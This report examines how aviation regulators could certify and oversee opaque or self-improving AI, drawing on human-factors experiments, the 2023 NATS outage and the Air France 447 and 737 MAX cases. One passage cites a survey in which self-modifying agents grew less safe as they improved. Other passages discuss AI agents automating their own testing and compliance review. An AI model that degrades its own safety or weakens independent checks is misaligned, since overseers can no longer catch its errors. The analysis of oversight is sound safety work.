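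*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, later explained why such systems had not entered civil service. It noted that certification expects developers to specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation. An adaptive controller determines part of its behaviour in flight, so its developers cannot specify all of it beforehand. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a study for the FAA, examined the same conflict with established software standards.

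Unlike the statistical methods, the control theorists' proofs of stability can cover every setting the controller might reach, including untested ones, so engineers don't need a new record for each setting. This is the kind of evidence the FAA wants for learning AI. But the proofs depend on equations that describe how an aircraft moves and on limits to how fast the controller can adapt. No comparable equations describe how storms, airlines and airports will interact over a whole country, so a similar proof for a self-improving routing tool seems a long way off.

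### When AI prepares every frozen release

EASA's proposed rules ban learning in use, which would have ruled out how both the MH-96 and the F-15 adapted if they had used machine learning in a civil aircraft. But the ban would not stop a company from automating all the work between releases. An AI agent could collect the week's traffic recordings, label them, retrain the conflict-detection aid, rewrite the surrounding code, generate and run tests, and draft the compliance report. The system as a whole would then improve itself every week, even though each release stayed fixed while in use.

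Regulators can deal with this through aviation's existing rules for the tools that developers use. In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote that a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

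For the conflict-detection aid, this test would give different results at each step. A simple, separately written program could check the labels by recalculating how close each pair of aircraft came. Engineers could review the ordinary code. But nobody can fully verify the retrained network, so the training process seems to need qualification to the same level as the aid. If the training process includes another learned model, the developer has to assure that model too, and repeat this whenever its supplier releases a new one.

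Independence is also hard to achieve. If one AI model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way both times, and the faulty code will pass. Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On average, each version failed on 0.07 percent of a million test inputs. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together on about one input in 2 million. Versions failed together far more often than that, probably because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily share more mistakes than separate teams of people.

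Self-modifying software agents outside aviation give another reason for caution. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined in every form of self-modification it examined, including changes to an agent's model, memory and tools. One agent that learned to operate a computer completed 39.5 percent of a set of unsafe tasks before its self-improvement and 55.3 percent afterwards. Whether a loop with no human input can preserve safety is still an open question, according to the survey. These agents did not fly aircraft or face anything like certification, so the figures don't transfer directly to aviation. But the results show that a system can get better at its main task while getting worse in ways that its training did not measure.

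The ban on learning in use helps by giving people a chance to examine each version, but it isn't enough. If AI tools shorten development from a year to a week and the examiners still need three months, the company will have a strong reason to automate the examination too. EASA reportedly excludes AI verification tools used without independent human checks. That would keep people involved in the examination, but their time would limit how often new versions could appear.

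The FAA hopes that language models may eventually help regulators by reviewing all the compliance material for an aircraft and finding gaps that no single person could. That could make examinations faster and more thorough. But if the company used a similar model to write the material, both models might miss the same error, and the regulator's review would no longer be the independent check that EASA's test requires.

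## Can people oversee a system they do not understand?

Testing before release can miss rare errors, so passengers partly depend on people catching them once the system is in use. The FAA relies on this for SMART, whose recommendations go through several offices before a facility manager accepts them. But people who can reject a recommendation may still have little chance of spotting a mistake in it.

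Catching a system's error takes four steps. Suppose a controller receives an instruction from a conflict-detection aid to climb an airliner, but the climb would take it close to another aircraft. The controller has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the fault, decide what to do, and act before the aircraft get too close.

Opacity mainly makes a system's behaviour harder to diagnose. A controller can see on the radar that an automated aid's instruction looks wrong without knowing the reasons for it. It is much harder to tell whether the aid has assumed the wrong climb rate, lost track of another aircraft or detected a hazard that the controller has missed. The controller therefore doesn't know whether to reject one instruction or stop using the aid altogether.

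Whether people notice a problem and act in time depends more on how much of the job they still do than on how well they understand the system. Automation can make people worse at noticing and acting even when engineers understand it completely, and most of the experiments tested automation of this well-understood kind.

### When a conflict-detection aid fails

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one conflict than controllers working without it. This shows that experienced people can miss something with an aid that they would have caught alone, but one conflict is too little evidence to conclude that an imperfect aid does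 more harm than good overall.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of aid, using 204 students trained on a simplified air traffic control task. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. For half the students, the aid highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would conflict. For the others, the aid resolved conflicts by climbing one aircraft 1,000 feet. Both aids missed the same six conflicts. Students whose aid normally resolved conflicts took longer to deal with the missed ones than students whose aid only highlighted pairs.

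Students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. They resolved more when their trust in the aid rose, although an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. People's stated trust in an aid therefore seems a poor guide to whether they will catch its failures.

The slower response fits the lumberjack effect, in which more automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. The name comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that ranked systems by how much of the work they automated. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work that people had to take back after the automation broke down. Comparing aids that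 only analysed information with aids that also chose or carried out an action gave correlations of +0.68 and −0.90.

The last figure comes from six experiments at most. Rank correlations also give only the direction and consistency of an effect, so nobody can convert −0.34 into a number of missed conflicts. Still, the boundary matters for regulation. On EASA's scale it falls between Level 1A, where software helps a person analyse information, and Level 1B, where it helps the person choose. EASA gives the user full authority at both levels, but at Level 1B people may already lose some of their ability to take over.

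More recent work complicates the idea that less automation is safer. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 participants a highlighting aid, a resolving aid or both, and made the automation fail once. The table compares the other groups with the group that had only the resolving aid.

| Aids provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
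|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Participants with both aids also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting still worked. But misses increased most with the simplest aid. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to know where to look, so they overlooked unmarked aircraft. An aid that makes no decisions can still weaken oversight if it controls what people pay attention to.

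Even an aid that works correctly may draw controllers' attention away from the traffic. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) investigated cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close although the conflict-detection tool had worked as designed. Their eye-tracking study suggests that the more time controllers spend examining the tool's alerts, the less time they have to search the traffic for themselves.

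### How accurate an aid has to be

An imperfect aid can still help despite these costs. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues combined 12 studies for the FAA in *Separation Management* (2012) and estimated that an aid starts to help once it is right about 65 percent of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent.

It is also unclear what to count as a success. Rein and colleagues examined the FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns controllers of likely conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It scored above 65 percent when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unmarked, and below 39 percent without that credit.

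Suppose a conflict-detection aid examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It marks five of the real conflicts, misses the other five and raises 15 false alarms. It is right about 980 of the 1,000 pairs, or 98 percent. If we ignore the 975 pairs that it correctly left alone, it is right in only five of the remaining 25 cases, or 20 percent. A controller who reads "98 percent accurate" in the manual might reasonably stop looking for conflicts the aid has missed, although it misses half of all conflicts.

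### Pilots who noticed the fault but still followed it

An overseer also needs to be able to do the job. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off.

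The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Flying the arrival entirely by hand, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight without the computer that normally handles navigation. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should abandon the approach if they couldn't see the runway, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error.

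The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
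| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many failed at a later step. With the altimeter and heading faults, correct instruments were available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots didn't visibly check them. With the airspeed fault, almost everyone eventually found the cause, but only after slowing the aircraft until the stall warning sounded. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

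Attention seems to be part of the explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and about 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

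Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before their years with automation, so the experiment cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. The sample was also small, at sixteen volunteers. Even so, the results are a warning for anyone who plans to use people as a backup. The pilots were using conventional instruments and could compare them with others, while a dispatcher who gets a strange route from an opaque tool may have nothing to check it against.

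Traffic managers' skills could decline in the same way. If a routing tool prepares every plan, they may remember how to enter a route but get out of practice at working out how a storm will affect the whole network. They would need that skill to judge the tool's unusual proposals.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Pilots' associations want AI systems to show how they arrived at their options, and explanations are the most obvious remedy for opacity. MAHALO, a European research project, tested this idea with machine-learning software that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. According to its report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the researchers wanted to compare conformance, which is how closely the advice matches the way an air traffic controller would solve the problem, with transparency, which is how much the display reveals about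 the advice. The project ran four simulations in several countries. The last involved 16 Swedish controllers in Malmö and used eye-tracking equipment, according to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs Europe's air traffic research, reports that controllers' agreement with the advice depended significantly on conformance, which also lowered their workload ratings. Conformance and transparency may also have affected each other, but that result was not statistically significant.

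Controllers may reasonably prefer familiar advice because they can check it quickly and fit it into their plans. But their agreement is valuable only when the advice is right. If a controller tends to overlook slow climbs, an aid that imitates that controller may overlook them too, and the controller will agree with its advice. A company could therefore increase acceptance by retraining its aid to propose what controllers already think, without improving safety.

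Researchers testing whether an explanation improves oversight have to count two kinds of mistake, because an explanation can reduce one and increase the other. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls them misuse (accepting incorrect advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice).

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. Without explanations, a dispatcher accepts 70 of the 90 good ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones. With explanations, the dispatcher accepts 88 good ones and 8 bad ones. The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 75 to 90, but the dispatcher now catches only two of the tool's errors instead of five. If a wrongly rejected route wastes ten minutes and a wrongly accepted one leads into a thunderstorm, the explanations may have made flying more dangerous.

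MAHALO's main findings concern agreement and workload, so they do not establish that explanations help controllers catch wrong advice. The 2026 comparison of the Hawk and Falcon programs does not establish this either. Controllers found the rule-following program easier to interpret, but they could still miss its errors.

Bowden and colleagues' 2025 experiment is a closer test of oversight because it measured whether people caught a failure. People worked with an aid that acted on conflicts, while highlighting showed them which aircraft might conflict, which is not quite an explanation. The highlighting helped when it was right and made people miss more when it was wrong. An explanation based on the same mistaken picture of the traffic as the advice would probably also mislead people.

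The most useful explanations are probably those that people can check against something else. If an aid's explanation for turning an aircraft is that another one is climbing towards it at 2,000 feet a minute, the controller can check the radar and see if the other aircraft is climbing at only 1,000. A confidence score of 94 percent gives the controller nothing to check.

### How one flight plan stopped Britain's flight-planning system

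People can also operate conventional software without fully understanding it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how, on 28 August 2023, one flight plan shut down the system that processed flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic service.

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan followed the international rules. EUROCONTROL's system added extra waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does, and sent the plan to Britain. The NATS software then searched for the point at which the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. Next it checked DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

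The software had therefore found a flight that left Britain long before it arrived. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from reaching controllers. A backup system running the same software took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

NATS engineers knew at once that the system had stopped, but finding the cause took more than four hours, and some airlines and airports did not find out about the failure for more than two hours.

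| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering plans by hand |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | That engineer's team contacts a system specialist, who is on call at home |
| 11:00 | Limits on the number of flights take effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives on site |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a design expert |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
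| 12:39 | NATS speaks to the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The supplier tells engineers how to isolate the faulty message |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting could not help, because a separate message system kept the flight plan at the front of its queue until the planning software confirmed processing it. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system sent the plan again and caused another shutdown. NATS engineers knew both systems well, but the supplier knew more about how the two worked together. The supplier estimated that it found a solution within 30 minutes of the call.

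The review also found that the design expert did not recognise the fault message, that documents did not clearly show how the systems were connected, and that no single person was in charge of the incident. The supplier told the review that NATS had specified how to handle duplicate waypoints, but that programmers had left out the necessary logic. This account may be incomplete, because NATS gave the regulator new information about the cause in July 2024.

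The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by over three hours, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review into August 2023 NATS Flight Planning System*. The review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It recorded no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, because the software stopped instead of passing on doubtful data and NATS limited traffic to what its staff could handle.

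The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without this failure. Under the statistical rule for failure-free tests, that record would have supported a claim that fewer than one plan in 5 million causes such a failure. That claim could well have been true even though the failure occurred.

An opaque model would have made parts of the recovery harder. Engineers could still have found and removed the message that triggered the shutdown, since that only required understanding the queue. But NATS then identified the four conditions that had to coincide to cause the failure, and added filters to block them. With a neural network, engineers might have been able to block that one flight plan without knowing which others would cause the same problem.

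The failure also shows how little of the software's work people can take over when it fails. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times. NATS estimated that reaching 80 percent of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and that the extra manual work would introduce too many errors. The review agreed that the extra staff were not justified. An airline or the FAA would face a similar problem if it relied on planners to replace a failed routing tool.

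### What simulators cannot show

The aids in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment missed six conflicts in an hour and a half. A real aid should fail far less often. If it misses one conflict in 10,000, a controller who handles 20 conflicts a shift for 200 shifts a year will see a failure about once every two and a half years. No experiment can reproduce a gap that long, and people who volunteer for a simulation probably expect something to go wrong.

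Short experiments are normal in this field. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a 24-minute air traffic simulation, with eight minutes each of high automation, ordinary equipment, and high automation with malfunctions. A simulation this short can measure how people react to a sudden change, but not how their habits change over years.

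Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in real control rooms. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one may not carry over to the other. The experimental results are also mixed. A 1989 study in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* did not support the prediction that people watching simulated traffic would become less alert with a computer aid and detect fewer of its failures.

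The doubts apply more strongly to good results than to bad ones. If rested volunteers who expect a fault still miss it, tired controllers who have not seen one for years will probably miss it too. But volunteers catching the fault is much weaker evidence that controllers would catch it.

Experimental findings may also depend on how the participants learned the job. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered manual flying first, and may not hold if training is reduced. A controller who has used a conflict-detection aid since the first day of training may never have learned to detect conflicts unaided. With a self-improving system, even long experience may lose its value, because the next version can fail in ways the controller has never seen.

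### What real oversight requires

The minimum conditions for oversight follow from the four steps. A person who approves a system's output needs enough time, independent information, the competence to use that information and the authority to act on it. The organisation also needs to measure whether the person catches errors.

A human overseer has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before harm occurs. Suppose two aircraft will come too close in 120 seconds. If the controller needs 40 seconds to notice, 45 to diagnose, 15 to decide and 30 to get the aircraft to turn, the total is 130 seconds, 10 more than are available. Noticing the problem 23.6 seconds sooner, the improvement in Bowden and colleagues' experiment, would cut the total to about 106 seconds. Designers can therefore improve oversight more by shortening these steps than by adding an explanation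 that takes 20 seconds to read. A dispatcher reviewing a route hours before departure has more time, but only if the airline doesn't assign that dispatcher hundreds of other flights.

People overseeing a system need information from a source other than that system. A traffic manager therefore needs a separate weather forecast and an easy way to compare it with the tool's main assumptions. The organisation should also keep an up-to-date description of how its systems connect, which NATS engineers lacked when they needed it.

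Competence requires regular practice without the tool, including practice with unfamiliar faults. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better with the three faults, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. Staff would need to learn how each new version of a self-improving system behaves before they supervise it, so training may limit how often the maker can release updates. Control centre staff do not have to understand every part of the system, but they must be able to quickly reach someone who understands more. NATS might have saved hours by calling its supplier earlier.

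Oversight requires the authority to switch the system off as well as to reject a single recommendation. That authority should belong to a named person, and using it in good faith should not damage that person's career. Otherwise, people may protect themselves by following advice they doubt. The authority also depends on having a backup, because a manager who knows that switching off the routing tool will ground half the day's flights is unlikely to do it on a suspicion.

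Override rates are the easiest part of oversight to record, but they are easily misread because they don't show which recommendations were rejected. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. One dispatcher rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 120 good ones. Another rejects 200 at random, which on average includes only two of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 2 percent, but the first prevents most of the errors and the second prevents almost none. A rate of zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking.

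Organisations therefore need to know which overrides were right. They can review a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, and plant errors in practice sessions that use recorded traffic. If a team catches all of 60 planted errors, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 percent of errors like those. The test would have to include errors like the tool's real ones, and the organisation would have to repeat it when a new version brought new kinds of error. The FAA has published neither an override rate for SMART nor a test of this kind.

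Some jobs cannot meet these conditions. A pilot with about five seconds to respond to a collision warning has no time to diagnose it, so the designer should have to show that the system is safe without counting the pilot's judgement as a safeguard. Route planning can meet them if the people who check the plans have the time, separate data and practice to find a bad one.

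## Who answers when an opaque system fails?

If nobody catches a bad route and people die, their families will want to know why it happened, who will compensate them and whether anyone deserves punishment. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Others worry that the blame will fall on a pilot or controller who had little control over the machine. Courts can often order compensation without settling who is to blame.

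### Why learning might leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control and answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
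3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after delivery. The manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour, and cannot read what a neural network has learned.
4. The operator often cannot control it either, because it has better information or works too fast for anyone to supervise.
5. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept some harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

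Matthias thinks giving up learning systems is unrealistic, since simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and no engineer could have predicted this one.

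The third step is much weaker for learned AI, because the manufacturer can test the frozen version that airlines will use. Weekly retraining would bring back part of the problem.

The first step may also demand too much knowledge. Matthias says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But aviation has never required such guarantees. An engineer who approves a pump knows only that failures should be rare enough, not on which flight it will fail, and we still hold the manufacturer responsible for it. It is hard to see why a neural network should be different if its maker has good evidence of how often it fails. If the maker lacks that evidence, we can hold it responsible for releasing the network anyway.

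Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. Matthias treats that as a separate point, but it is probably the main one in aviation, where companies need approval before they can sell safety-critical equipment.

### Blaming the people who chose the risk

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give a fuller version of this reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour, can deserve blame for that decision, and so can the head of the safety agency that allows it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider blaming the developers more controversial, because developers have less power over such decisions. By the same reasoning, an official who introduced a routing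 tool without adequate tests would answer for introducing it, even if nobody could have foreseen the route that caused the harm.

This works well against recklessness but less well when everyone has been careful. If a company tests a tool thoroughly and discloses the remaining risk, and the regulator reasonably accepts that risk, an accident may be nobody's fault. The philosophers Simpson and Müller find this tolerable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and they would accept similar accidents with AI if its makers had reduced the risk, both overall and for each person exposed to it, as far as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could let engineers decide what counts as reasonable care. In aviation, regulators set the limits, which partly meets the objection, but they rely on engineers to tell them whether a network is within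 those limits.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace a machine's actions to people, those people are responsible. If we can't, there is no suitable target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one. This is a reasonable answer about blame, but a victim's family also needs an explanation and money, and could be owed both even if nobody deserved punishment.

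### Four gaps, four remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate these needs. They describe four gaps, which the table applies to a routing tool.

| Gap | How it could arise with a routing tool | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody could have foreseen the error, so nobody deserves blame | Named people approve each release and know its limits |
| Moral accountability | A dispatcher cannot tell a captain why the tool chose a route | The tool shows its main assumptions, and staff learn what they mean |
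| Public accountability | A public agency cannot explain a decision because a private supplier holds the data | The contract gives auditors access |
| Active responsibility | Engineers look only at fuel savings, and nobody thinks it is their job to look for harm | Someone has that duty before the release |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay a family without explaining what went wrong, and an explainable algorithm might still not show who should have acted. The gaps can also appear when the system does not learn, because in a large organisation many people may each contribute a little to a bad result.

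One of their proposed conditions, called tracing, is that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand its capabilities and limits well enough and know that they may have to answer for what it does. This is stricter than putting a human in the loop. A facility manager who approves a routing tool's plan without knowing where the tool is weak would not satisfy it. An organisation can check the condition before an accident, while it still has time to train that person or appoint another.

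### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. Some choices are tragic because every option violates a real duty. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will fail one of them, and has to live with it. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it and bearing the burden. Handing it to a machine could spare everybody that burden, but only if we don't then blame a person for what the machine chooses.

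Danaher makes this claim only for some cases, and warns that some machines add to the burden because a designer has to decide in advance whom to sacrifice. The claim fits few cases in aviation. A controller with two aircraft short of fuel and one usable runway might face a tragic choice, but a routing tool mostly trades delay against fuel. Automation also doesn't always remove the choice. The engineers who set the penalties in ACAS X made a choice in advance that a pilot would otherwise have made in flight.

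### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) has the opposite worry to Matthias. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the technology is protected at the person's expense.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering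 the nose, but this crew never kept it down long enough, and the aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the tubes froze.

Elish draws attention to the controls and warnings the pilots had to work with. The two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

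French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, training and the crew's response. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish finds a similar bias in certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and this one had not failed in any way its certification covered. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. A routing tool could put traffic managers in the same position if its safety case assumes that they will reject bad plans, because every bad plan that gets through will then look like their failure.

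Elish doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes, and the article is about whom the public blames, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable. It also includes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they couldn't see the malfunction and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Users of an opaque tool may also be unable to see its errors, but a midair collision would be on the news within minutes.

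ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that in May the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the 2023 acquittals of Airbus and Air France over the crash of Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 per death. Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

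In September another Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same amount over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger* reports that the anti-icing system was off, and that the crew did not respond properly when ice in the sensors slowed the engines. The court found that Swiftair's negligence in training the crew had contributed to the accident. A Spanish court had dropped the case in 2016.

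These rulings suggest that aviation's usual problem has been misplaced blame, which courts correct slowly if at all. The Flight 447 convictions took almost 17 years. After the Überlingen collision, a bereaved father killed the controller in 2004, three years before a Swiss court convicted four of the controller's colleagues. Misplaced blame also affects safety, because a company that can attribute an accident to the crew has less reason to replace parts quickly. Airbus had already begun to replace the speed sensors on other A330s before Flight 447 crashed.

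### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX crashes are a useful test of both theories because the software was simple. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which could push the nose up in some conditions, so it added a program called MCAS to push the nose down. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail if a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

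MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and pushed the nose down when that sensor's reading was high. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high, so a sensor stuck at a false high reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. None of this behavior was learned from data, and any engineer with access to the design could have understood it.

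Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals for 737 MAX pilots. It had presented the MAX as an update that would need little extra training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The two had learned that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than they had told the group, but they did not correct the information. The group then left MCAS out of its training report.

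In its safety assessment, Boeing also assumed that crews would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that assumption and found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all the other alerts that a faulty sensor sets off. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. This is close to what Elish describes, since Boeing had relied on pilots as a safeguard and then pointed to their actions when it failed.

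The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. The Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed not to prosecute if it met conditions. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department negotiated a new deal that required no guilty plea. Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a criminal case* that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment.

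O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. It refused to rehear the case in May, as Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

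The deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance programmes, and pay $444.5 million to the victims' families, or nearly $1.3 million for each person killed. Boeing has also paid to settle civil claims, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third jury trial over damages. Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. The only person to stand trial over the deception was Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The nearest person who takes the blame can therefore be a company employee as well as a pilot in the cockpit.

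Matthias's theory cannot explain this outcome, because people at Boeing knew what the software did. Many employees shared responsibility, and prosecutors doubted that they could win. A company can evidently avoid conviction even when the system that failed was not a learning machine.

The criminal charge concerned deception, not the deaths. But the families' lawyer argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. With an opaque learned system, there might be no lie to prosecute, because engineers can't conceal a flaw they don't know about. Matthias's gap is therefore most likely to appear in criminal law. The maker could still tell pilots what a system does and how to switch it off, as they have demanded, which would have helped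 the MAX crews.

### What airlines and governments owe

Compensation law depends much less on who understood the system. Most international flights come under the Montreal Convention of 1999. If a passenger is killed or injured in an accident on board, the airline must pay proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies (a little over $200,000), however careful it was. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

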